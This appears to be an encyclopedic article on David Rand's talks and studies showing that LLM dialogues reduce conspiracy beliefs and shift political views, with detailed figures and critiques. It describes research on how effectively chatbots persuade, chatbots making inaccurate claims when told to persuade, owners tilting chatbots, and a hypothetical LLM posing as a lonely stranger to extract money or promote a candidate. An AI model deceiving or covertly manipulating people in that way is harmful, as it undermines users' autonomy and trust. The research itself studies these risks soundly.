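# David G. Rand's interviews and talks on AI chatbots and conspiracy beliefs

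## 2024: the conspiracy study and how Rand presented it to the public

David G. Rand is a behavioural scientist who studies misinformation and human cooperation. He is a professor at Cornell University, and the Wexner Foundation, which later hosted a talk by him, lists earlier posts at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In September 2024 he and the psychologists Thomas Costello and Gordon Pennycook published an experiment in the journal *Science* in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI chatbot for about eight minutes. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. The chatbot, DebunkBot, ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can hold a written conversation. Rand has been explaining the result in interviews, podcasts and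 lectures since then.

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of a secret plot by powerful people. Some are true, such as Watergate, but those in the study were mostly false. Psychologists had largely held that people adopt such theories to meet a need, such as feeling in control, and therefore dismiss evidence against them. Rand shared this view. In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Masters of Scale*, "Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?", he recalled that when reporters asked him how to talk somebody out of a conspiracy theory, he used to call it "a lost cause". But in seven or eight years of research, he and Pennycook had found that people often share false news because they do not stop to think about whether it is accurate, and that they do adjust their beliefs when shown a correction, though usually not by much. The chatbot experiment tested whether stronger evidence would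 change conspiracy beliefs, the kind that seemed least likely to respond to it.

### How the experiment worked

Rand gave a detailed early account of the study on 22 May 2024 at Betaworks, a technology investor in New York, four months before *Science* published the paper. Justin Hendrix, editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, moderated the event and published the transcript as *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs* (Hendrix, 2024).

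Participants took an online survey with GPT-4 Turbo built in. They first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they saw for it. The AI condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (no belief) to 100 (complete belief). The team then dropped anyone who named no conspiracy theory or gave a rating under 50.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to two groups. In the treatment group, they gave the AI the participant's theory, evidence and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The control group talked to the same AI about something harmless, such as cats and dogs or the American medical system, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the argument from the effect of talking to an AI. Both conversations ran for three rounds, and then everyone rated the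 same sentence again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI, though the survey presented the exercise as research on how people and AI discuss complicated topics. The study's main novelty was its free-text opening. Earlier studies had used a fixed list of theories and a standard rebuttal for each, whereas GPT-4 Turbo could respond to the specific evidence each participant found convincing.

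The team ran the experiment twice. Study 1 began with a list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories for participants to rate, and Rand told the Betaworks audience that many people then simply named one from the list. The team left the list out of Study 2.

### What the 20 percent figure means

The Los Angeles Times article *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their...* (2024) reports that in Study 1 belief fell by 21 percent in the treatment group and 1 percent in the control group. In Study 2 it fell by 19.4 and 2.9 percent. Subtracting the control group's decline leaves about 20 percent for Study 1 and 16.5 percent for Study 2, so the "20 percent" that Rand usually quotes is about right for Study 1 but slightly high for Study 2.

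These are percentages of the starting rating. Popular Science's *How an AI 'debunkbot' can change a conspiracy theorist's mind* (2024) gives the fall as 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. If that is a fifth of the starting rating, the average participant started in the low 80s and finished in the mid 60s. That is a large drop for eight minutes of reading and typing, but the average participant still ended on the believing side of the scale.

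Psychologists often express such a change as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around their average). They conventionally call 0.8 large. In the slides for his Wexner talk, *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand put the effect size for Study 1 at 1.1.

About a quarter of the treated participants ended below 50, the line the researchers drew between believing and not believing. The Los Angeles Times reports 27 percent, which Rand rounds to 25. The threshold is crude, because a drop from 52 to 48 crosses it and a drop from 100 to 55 does not. In *MIT study: An AI chatbot can reduce belief in conspiracy theories*, an article for MIT's business school, Walsh describes the participants who ended below 50 as having become "uncertain", which is about the strongest description that a score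 just under 50 supports.

The researchers contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months, and both times the reduction in belief was intact. Rand told the Betaworks audience that this surprised him more than almost anything else in the results, and he took it as a sign that the chatbot had taught people something rather than merely worn them down. The follow-ups also help address the worry that people lower their self-reported belief to be agreeable to whoever has just argued with them, since politeness towards a chatbot should not last two months.

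Belief in the 15 listed theories also fell, although each conversation had covered only one theory. Participants became more willing to ignore or block social media accounts that spread conspiracy theories. When someone named a real conspiracy, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret drug and interrogation experiments, the chatbot did not talk them out of believing it.

That last result matters because a persuasive chatbot could just as easily mislead people. To test the chatbot's accuracy, the team picked one conversation for each conspiracy topic and hired a professional fact-checker to review the 128 claims they contained. The checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. Rand said the chatbot was accurate because people have written a great deal about these theories online, so the model's training data covered them well.

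If he is right, the chatbot might be both less accurate and less persuasive about a story only days old, a point Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon raised in a commentary for *Science*. The team had already run a first test of this in the week after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, giving the AI reliable reports of the shooting. Belief in theories about the attack fell by 6 or 7 points, which Costello called "a noticeable effect" in the Los Angeles Times. A year later Rand told Masters of Scale that the chatbot had worked "just about as well" on the shooting as on the classic theories, although the 2024 figures show it had worked less than half as well.

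### The 2026 correction

In 2026 *Science* gave the paper an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while a journal looks into a problem. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not screened participants as the manuscript described, and that an error in merging code had put stray rows into the public dataset. The authors had reported both faults to the journal themselves, and they said that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

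Costello, Pennycook and Rand released their corrected data on 29 September 2026 as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), the archive first released with the paper. Study 1 now has 748 participants and Study 2 has 1,346. The total is 2,094, down from 2,190 in the 2024 coverage, and 2,044 of these participants have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The average fall in belief is still about 20 percent. The authors also stand by their findings that the effect persisted for two months, extended to other conspiracy theories and occurred among entrenched believers. The result for one minor outcome, people's intention to join a protest, now uses only one of Study 2's two survey waves.

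Rand gives larger sample sizes than any of these. His slides list 1,055 people in Study 1, and in interviews he mentions a thousand and then two thousand. He is probably counting everyone he recruited. The Los Angeles Times reported that 72 percent of those asked described a conspiracy theory, which would be about 760 of the 1,055.

A reanalysis by the original team can show only that the mistakes did not produce the result. New data from other researchers is better evidence. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

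### The 9/11 believer

Rand nearly always explains the study through one participant, who was completely certain (100 out of 100) that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. This person began by pointing out that World Trade Center Building 7, a smaller neighbour of the twin towers, collapsed although no plane had hit it. They also argued that President Bush must have already known about the attacks, because he kept reading to schoolchildren after an aide whispered the news to him.

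The chatbot accepted both facts but explained them differently. It said that debris from one of the towers had struck Building 7 and set it on fire. It also said that Bush was trying not to start a panic, though people have argued over whether he reacted well.

The participant then brought up reports of a controlled demolition set up in the basement, and added that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot replied that the supposed explosions were the sound of floors falling on one another, and that wiring a building that size takes months and could hardly have gone unnoticed. The participant was right about the jet fuel, which burns at about 1,000 degrees Celsius, while steel melts at about 1,500. But steel loses half its strength at around 650 degrees, and a weakened frame can fall without melting.

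Rand's account to Masters of Scale includes a further exchange. The participant asked how the hijackers had entered the country so easily and taken flying lessons. The chatbot answered that no security procedures existed before the attacks to watch for such a thing. The participant said thank you and rated the theory at 40.

The exchange illustrates Rand's point well, because almost all of the participant's facts were true. The conclusion the participant drew from them was wrong, but few relatives at a dinner table know enough about both structural steel and demolition work to give the ordinary explanation. Some details differ between tellings. The podcast's automatic transcript credits the Building 7 investigation to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology carried it out.

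The story is misleading as an example of the typical result, because this participant's belief fell by 60 points, more than three times the average. Rand admitted to Masters of Scale that it was "a particularly good one". He had not said so at Betaworks, although he had already given the audience the average.

### What Rand said and what the press reported

The publicity after Betaworks began in September, when the paper appeared and Rand and Pennycook spoke to reporters at a press briefing. On 30 September Rand gave a lecture at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School with the same title as the paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). In October all three authors were guests on the psychology podcast You Are Not So Smart, in the episode *An interview with the scientists who created Debunkbot*. On 28 October Rand spoke to visitors at his university's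 museum. The MIT Museum's notice for that afternoon, *Debunkbot.com*, advertised a talk on how LLMs "can help create a better-informed public".

His message hardly varied. "It seemed like it worked and it worked quite broadly," he said at the briefing. He told The New York Times that the facts and evidence "are really doing the work here", a line MIT News also quoted. He told the Los Angeles Times that the conversations "really fundamentally changed people's minds". This was the strongest of his 2024 statements and the hardest to reconcile with participants' average belief, which was still in the mid 60s after the conversations. In the same article, Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, drew the opposite conclusion. He saw "more resistance than there is open-mindedness" in the fact that most participants kept their belief after hearing good rebuttals from a competent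 and respectful chatbot.

Much of the coverage claimed more than Rand did. McGirt (2024), in *Can AI wrest us from the grip of conspiracy theories?*, credited the chatbot with "a 20% success rate", mistaking an average fall in belief for the share of people converted. Popular Science wrote that around a quarter of participants had disavowed their theory entirely, though many of them may have finished at 40 or 45 out of 100. The German broadcaster DW reported that a fact-checker had verified every response, but the check covered 128 claims. Nautilus attributed part of the effect to "Socratic questioning", although Rand had explicitly said at Betaworks that the chatbot did not use this method. It politely told people that they were wrong and explained why. Semafor worded its claim most carefully, writing in *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024) that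 chatbots changed minds "at least some of the time".

The exaggeration continued in 2026, when The Wall Street Journal introduced an interview with Rand, later reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima, by saying that most participants changed their minds and still held their new views two months later. Rand had told the Betaworks audience in 2024 that 25 percent stopped believing, and in 2025 he pointed out on Masters of Scale that 75 percent did not. Even a looser meaning of "changed their minds" does not support "most", since Nautilus reported that a quarter of participants crossed over into doubt and another quarter became more tentative, about half in total.

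## 2024 to 2025: why Rand says evidence changes believers' minds

Rand now argues that many people who believe conspiracy theories have never heard a good answer to the evidence that convinced them. He once shared the opposing view, that these theories meet a need and believers therefore dismiss contrary evidence. Both explanations fit the common experience that arguing with believers rarely works, but they differ on whether much better arguments should change believers' minds. Rand could test this with a chatbot able to respond to almost any claim.

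Rand expected the experiment to fail. In his July 2025 interview for *Pioneers of AI*, a Masters of Scale series, he recalled telling Costello, who wanted to try several prompts, to pick one and not "sink too much time into it". His doubts were consistent with what he used to tell reporters, that committed believers were a lost cause and the effort should go into keeping others from joining them. They fit less well with his statement in the same interview that the research was largely meant to challenge the needs explanation. Perhaps he thought the alternative was worth testing but probably wrong.

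### Why believers might not have heard the answers

Rand gives a partly social explanation for how someone can be certain of a 9/11 conspiracy theory without ever having heard the case against it. People watch persuasive videos and do not look for rebuttals, and their relatives would rather change the subject at Thanksgiving than argue. An overconfident person then takes the silence for agreement. Rand told Masters of Scale that he and Pennycook had found that believers greatly overestimate how many other people share their theory, and that overconfidence in one's own abilities strongly predicts conspiracy belief.

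The other part of his explanation is that people believe the same theory for different reasons. At Betaworks he told Hendrix that when an expert debates a conspiracy theorist, the theorist brings up some obscure claim, and the expert, who has never heard of it, can only reply that it sounds bogus. Data from a later study support him. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues counted the claims people made for each of six theories. For the "Great Replacement", the idea that Jewish groups are deliberately changing America's population, 60 percent of the claims were each made by only one participant. For the other five theories, the share was between 31 and 53 percent. A standard leaflet would miss much of what these people found convincing.

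### Whether it matters that the arguer is a machine

In May 2024 Rand told Hendrix it seemed "quite likely" that people were less defensive with an AI and more willing to engage with it, though he had no experiment to show this. Testing the idea would have meant deceiving participants, which his team tries to avoid. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote so much so quickly that nobody would have believed a person was typing.

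By September 2024 Rand was telling reporters that facts and evidence changed believers' minds. In 2025 he told Masters of Scale that the team's theory "going into the whole thing" had been that the effect had nothing to do with AI as such. That is hard to reconcile with what he had said at Betaworks, but by then he had an experiment to support his view.

Esther Boissin, a psychologist at Cornell, led that experiment, which appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus as *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025). According to Rand's slides, the team recruited 506 people and designed the chat so that it could plausibly be with a human. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, and separately varied whether the AI wrote in a more human way. Neither change made a significant difference, and a Bayes factor, which compares how well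 the data fit "no difference" and "some difference", strongly favoured no difference. The team got similar results for unfounded beliefs that involve no conspiracy.

This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine. But people tend to defer to experts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same words would work coming from a relative.

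A larger project removed other possible causes one at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report two experiments with 2,193 American adults. The first compared the standard debunking conversation with several variations, including these:

| Conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
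| AI told to keep its replies as short as it could | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI couldn't use facts, did reliably worse than the standard one. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories and metaphors, and belief hardly moved. This supports Rand's claim better than anything he had in 2024. The AI's manner may still matter, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. When the team pooled three experiments, each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the effect, although the beliefs of people with low trust still moved by nearly 11 points.

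Rand told Masters of Scale that the method "always works" and usually cuts belief by about 20 percent. It worked again in these experiments, but with smaller effects. The standard conversation cut belief by about 14 percent in the first experiment. In the second, which used a newer model, it cut belief by about 16 percent after subtracting the control group's decline.

*Just the Facts* gives less support to the other half of Rand's account, that believers have not heard the answers. In the second experiment, the team asked people whether they had heard many arguments against their belief and had discussed it with people who disagreed. If lack of exposure were the main obstacle, the people with the least exposure should have changed their beliefs most, but Costello and colleagues found no such pattern. People who said the counterarguments they had heard were weak changed their beliefs somewhat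 less than others, though on Rand's account they had the most to gain from better ones.

Neither result refutes Rand. The evidence for the second is statistically weak, and someone can hear dozens of arguments against a theory without hearing one that addresses their own reasons for believing it. But his claim that believers had never heard the evidence still rests mostly on an interpretation of what participants wrote in their conversations, whereas experiments directly support his claim that evidence can shift their views.

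### Antisemitism and the racial wealth gap

If needs and identity protect a belief from evidence, that protection should be strongest where prejudice is involved. So Rand's team studied antisemitic conspiracy theories, some of which are centuries old. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study, and Rand's Wexner talk was about it. He gave the talk in 2025 or later, since the slides cite the published version of Boissin's paper.

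In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues surveyed 2,432 Americans, divided about equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Half of them, 1,224 people, rated at least one of six antisemitic theories above 50. These people explained their belief and their evidence for it, and the researchers assigned them to one of three groups. One group discussed the theory with Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to debunk it. A control group talked to the same model about working from home. The third group had the same neutral conversation, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

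The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group, and by 9.3 points compared with the group that got the warning. The second comparison is more useful because the warning made the researchers' views obvious. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, the warning should have worked nearly as well. In his slides, Rand describes the warning group as one in which the AI tried to debunk the theory without evidence. That would have tested more directly whether facts matter, but it is not what the paper describes.

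The AI's arguments were mostly plain. When people thought the Rothschild and Soros families run the world, it pointed out that the Walmart heirs, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are all richer, and that George Soros lost money in 2008.

Rand said in a statement quoted by The Forward, a Jewish American news outlet, that "factual debunking works even for conspiracy theories with deep historical roots". The initial drop in belief supports this, since it was close to what the team had found for classic theories, but it lasted less well. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and was back up to 70.3 about five weeks later. The control group's belief drifted down over the same weeks, and by the team's main measure about half of the original effect remained. The conversation was also somewhat less effective for the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic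 theories overall.

In his slides, Rand also presents the study as evidence that antisemitic conspiracy theories cause antisemitism, but the data for this claim are weaker. Across all participants, the conversation did not change how favourably people viewed Jews. In a planned subgroup analysis of the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group. But five weeks later, a simple comparison of the groups no longer showed a significant difference.

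The racial wealth gap was another case where Rand expected to fail. He told Masters of Scale that his team gave Republicans statistics on how much more wealth white American families have than black ones, and asked how far the gap was explained by structural causes, such as the legacy of slavery, and by cultural or genetic ones. Participants wrote out their own explanation and then discussed it with an AI. Among those who had rejected the structural explanations, the share who said these made sense rose by 15 or 20 percentage points. Rand said many told the AI that nobody had explained it to them properly before.

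That fits his view that people seldom hear the other side's case. But he gave no sample size, control group result or follow-up, so the figure is weaker evidence than those from the conspiracy studies. How much of a wealth gap to attribute to slavery is also partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a plane hit Building 7, which a fact-checker can establish. An AI that changes people's minds on such a question has not necessarily corrected an error.

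### Theories about the attack on Donald Trump

All of these conversations drew on plenty of existing evidence. There was almost none in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and Rand thought DebunkBot might not be able to respond to conspiracy theories about it. Some people on the right suspected the Secret Service of letting the gunman through, and some on the left thought Trump had staged the attack.

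*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and adds a second experiment, run in the week after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. News coverage continued into December 2026, when Uko reported the work for the technology site New Atlas in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

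The analysis covers 472 believers in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk one. Half of the participants talked to an AI that tried to debunk their theory, a quarter debated cats and dogs with it, and a quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 things known about the event. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk one compared with the cats-and-dogs debate, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list.

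These results complicate the claim that facts cause the change in belief. Reading 15 relevant facts changed people's beliefs by only about a point more than talking about pets did. So the facts apparently have to answer what the particular person believes. Rand describes the method this way when he has time to explain it, although his later experiments on politics found that personalization adds little. A back-and-forth conversation is less important, since in *Just the Facts* a single AI message replying to the participant's own evidence had about 79 percent of the effect of the full dialogue.

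The Trump conversations also relied less on facts than those about classic theories. Costello and colleagues classified the AI's sentences and found more warnings against jumping to conclusions, more advice to rely on credible sources and more questions that invited people to reflect. Somewhat more information was available about Kirk's killer, though still less than for most classic theories, and the AI argued in those conversations much as it did in the classic ones. Yet belief fell by about the same amount in the Trump and Kirk experiments. The comparison is loose because the AI models and events differed, but it suggests that admitting how little is known can reduce belief about as much as presenting a modest number of facts. Rand had told Masters of Scale in 2025 that the AI set out what was known and called everything beyond that speculation.

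The AI can also get recent events wrong, a weakness that did not show up in the 2024 fact-check. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of these were with participants who counted as conspiracy believers, and leaving them out did not materially change the immediate results.

Rand also told Masters of Scale that debunking theories about the first attempt on Trump's life had made people less conspiratorial about the second, two months later. An earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* said that treated participants were "half as likely" to believe such theories. More precisely, the treatment cut the odds of a conspiratorial answer by about half, which is a smaller change than halving the number of believers when a belief is common.

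The team checked this in the Kirk experiment, using a plan they had registered in advance. About a month later, they asked 872 of the believers about a shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan. Those who had talked to DebunkBot were just as conspiratorial about it as those who had not. They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but the difference was no longer significant once the team adjusted for who had returned to the survey. In the paper, the team now calls the evidence for a lasting carry-over "suggestive", which is more cautious than what Rand said on the podcast.

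### Who takes part

At Betaworks, Rand himself raised the most obvious objection to all this work, that participants had signed up for a paid survey. He told Hendrix that the biggest open question was what would happen with "really hardcore conspiracy believers", and said he wanted to invite people on Reddit's conspiracy forums to talk to the AI. He also pointed out that the chatbot had worked even on participants who were 100 percent certain or who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. If it failed with the most committed, he added, it could still help the many "dabblers" who had only begun to take an interest.

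Later data mostly support the first reply, with some qualification. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) had already reported a smaller effect among people with entrenched beliefs, and quoted Costello as saying that the chatbot was "not a miracle cure". In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by about 8 points in the conversations that used evidence among people who said their theory was very important to them. The method also worked on people whose friends and family largely shared their belief. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Belief fell most among those who began with the strongest beliefs, though people near the top of a scale also have the most room to come down.

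All of these people had still agreed to complete a survey, and some dropped out. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking group and 3 left the cats-and-dogs group, which was half the size and had the same minimum conversation length. Those who left were no more conspiratorial than those who stayed, and the researchers counted the dropouts as not having changed their minds. Even so, the gap suggests that being argued with puts some people off, even when they have a financial reason to stay.

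Rand cites debunkbot.com as evidence from outside paid surveys. He told Masters of Scale that more than 100,000 people had visited the site without any real promotion, and that their belief in conspiracy theories fell at least as much as that of paid participants. This shows that the effect does not depend on payment. But people who seek out a site called DebunkBot are presumably more open to debunking than most, and Rand did not mention a control group for them.

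It is unclear how many of them believed what they typed. In the same interview, Rand recommended using the site to practice for a family argument by typing in what a relative says and seeing how the chatbot answers. His host, Rana el Kaliouby, said she had tried it with COVID theories but felt she would have to be a believer for it to work. Someone playing the part of a relative can give a high rating before the conversation and a low one afterwards without having changed their mind.

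Neither source of evidence covers committed believers who see an invitation to talk to DebunkBot and ignore it, and the needs explanation may still be right about them. Rand's experiments show that wanting to believe something does not stop most people from taking in contrary evidence once they see it. But he also says that people do not go looking for such evidence, and a strong need to believe could keep them from starting the conversation.

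Rabb and colleagues say a central challenge is getting believers to engage with debunking chatbots. They suggest building the chatbots into search engines and social media, advertising them, or having people believers trust recommend them. They also warn that believers may decide the chatbot is part of the conspiracy, and that trying to correct them could then strengthen their belief.

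## Late 2025 to 2026: what Rand says about elections and democracy

Rand worried early on that a chatbot that can weaken a conspiracy belief might also win votes. At Betaworks in May 2024, Hendrix asked him whether he found the spread of persuasive AI exciting or scary. "Definitely scary," Rand replied. Most public discussion was about fake images and videos, but he was more afraid of chatbots that build relationships with people. He imagined an LLM that poses as a lonely stranger who wants to chat. After two weeks of friendly conversation, it asks for money or mentions how great one of the presidential candidates is.

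His own experiments on politics tested the simpler case of a single conversation with a chatbot that participants knew was an AI. The two main papers came out on 4 December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. Rand explained both in *David Rand on how AI shapes our choices*, an episode of Cornell University's podcast Research Matters.

### Three national elections

For the *Nature* paper, whose first author is Hause Lin, the team recruited about 2,500 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated Donald Trump against Kamala Harris on a scale from 0 to 100, said how they would vote, and wrote about the political issue that mattered most to them. They then had three rounds of conversation with a version of GPT that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for Trump or Harris, and answered the same questions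 again.

In *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an episode of the Scaling Laws podcast from the legal affairs site Lawfare, Rand said that people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved three or four points towards that candidate in their ratings. He told Cornell University that among people who had not planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate, about one in 25 now said they would. When the team repeated the experiment just before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the figure was about one in ten.

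Rand thinks changing one in ten people's minds is a huge effect, because political scientists have found it nearly impossible to change people's minds about presidential candidates. Some people told him the effect was small, since nine out of ten had not changed their minds, and he recalled headlines saying that AI was not very persuasive. He estimates that even the American effect was three or four times what similar studies find for ordinary campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, that LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

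Rand thinks the American result was weaker because Americans had already heard almost everything there was to say about Trump. Consistent with this, less politically engaged participants changed their opinions more. A host of Scaling Laws suggested that Canada and Poland might simply be less polarized, but Rand said their voters' starting opinions were nearly as divided. He also admitted that three countries are too few to settle the question.

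As in the conspiracy experiments, the chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence. When the team banned them from using either, the chatbot arguing for Mark Carney in Canada said the economy was like a ship in choppy waters and needed an experienced captain. The ban cut the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland.

Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. The team used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to check the claims, so a conservative might suspect it of bias. Rand said politically balanced groups of people reviewed its results for 80 conversations and on average agreed with them every time. He thinks the models picked up the imbalance from the internet, where right-leaning content contains more false claims. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and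 Alessandro Nai, who found it uncomfortable that the chatbots spread these uneven inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

Roughly a third of the effect remained five weeks after the American conversations, about three weeks before the election. Rand considers that persistent, given how much campaigning people saw in between. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, and on Scaling Laws he said the effect on actual votes would "undoubtedly" be substantially smaller.

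### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The *Science* paper asked which changes to a chatbot make it more persuasive, and so what a regulator should worry about. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Rand among them, tested 19 LLMs on 707 British political issues. They collected 76,977 sets of answers, from more than 42,000 people according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Across the versions they tested, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. Some changes added to this much more than others:

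| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source LLMs) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

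The second and third rows show the effect of post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on a large body of text. Rand told Cornell University that the team had looked at four factors, but he covered only size, personalization and strategy before the conversation moved on. The fourth, post-training, matters a great deal for his question about regulation. With the reply-choosing method, a small open-source model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a rule that covered only the largest models would not apply to that small model.

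Rand described the results on strategy accurately. The instruction to use facts worked best. Two techniques from political psychology, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing begins by drawing out the other person's views and experiences, and moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

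Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. An LLM fact-checker, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was instructed to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect to 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of the claims inaccurate.

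The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A chatbot told to produce more facts apparently runs out of accurate ones. The inaccurate claims still seemed to work about as well as the accurate ones, which is bad for voters.

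Rand was less accurate about how long the effect lasted. He told Cornell University that about half of it remained after a month, but the paper reports 36 percent for one set of conversations and 42 percent for another.

### Does the argument have to fit the person?

The finding on personalization was awkward for Rand, who had said at Betaworks that an LLM could debunk conspiracy theories because it could answer whatever odd piece of evidence a believer brought up. He later told Cornell University that, "somewhat surprisingly" to him, tailoring the argument to the person made the British chatbots only about one percentage point more persuasive, which he compared to the effect of giving two extra facts. The average in the paper is smaller, at 0.43 points, and none of the personalization methods the team tried added more than one point.

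In one condition of the Polish experiment, the team told the chatbot to ignore what the person was saying and make arguments that would appeal to anyone, and it persuaded people just as well. A separate American team (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had similarly found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

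Personalization can mean fitting an argument to who someone is or answering what they have said. DebunkBot may need only the second, but this distinction is of limited help because the British and Polish studies involved it too. Some of the British chatbots received participants' written reasons for their views as well as their age and politics, and the Polish instruction was specifically to ignore what people said.

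The subject matter probably explains more. A voter can have a dozen reasons for preferring a candidate, and a good new argument about the economy may outweigh them without rebutting any of them. Someone who thinks 9/11 was an inside job because Building 7 fell without being hit by a plane still has that reason after hearing a strong general argument against the theory. The weak effect of the fact list in the Trump and Kirk experiments is consistent with this, but the list did not argue for anything, so giving DebunkBot the Polish instruction would be a better test.

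The political results suggest that knowing a believer's age or party would add little to a chatbot's attempt to debunk a conspiracy theory. They do not show that the chatbot could succeed while ignoring the believer's evidence. They also give less reason for the common fear that election campaigns will use personal data to find the message each voter cannot resist.

### Who instructs the chatbot

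By February 2026, Rand ranked the threat from the companies behind the popular chatbots highest. Millions of people already ask these systems for information and advice, and he thinks the answers are generally very good. But he told Scaling Laws that if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted people to think differently about some issue, it would be "trivial to just put the finger on the scale".

Rand's example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. He told Cornell University that Musk did not like Grok correcting him and so "put his thumb on the scale". But on Scaling Laws, Rand described a working paper in which three professional fact-checkers judged 100 posts from X. Grok 3, from before the change, and Grok 4, from after it, both agreed with the fact-checkers as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Rand said that whatever Musk had done did not seem to have affected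 these judgements much. The case shows that an owner may want to tilt a chatbot and has the means to try, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot's factual judgements are easy to tilt.

Rand's remedy is transparency about who is responsible for a chatbot and who told it what to do. Ideally, users would also see its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot and usually hides. He would also disclose the data used in any additional training. For political chatbots, he suggested a "paid for by" label like the one on campaign advertisements. He does not think it helps much to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

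He bases this partly on an experiment he described to Cornell University a few weeks after running it. He said that reminding people that AIs may have an agenda made the chatbot about half as persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), by Orchinik and Rand, reports the full results and adds a second experiment, for a total of 3,208 participants. The warning was a few sentences explaining that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. It reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, plus or minus about 11 points, and did not significantly lower their trust in AI in general.

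This supports Rand's claim that people let their guard down because they do not suspect a motive. It is less clear that they need to see the instructions, because in the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general warning alone.

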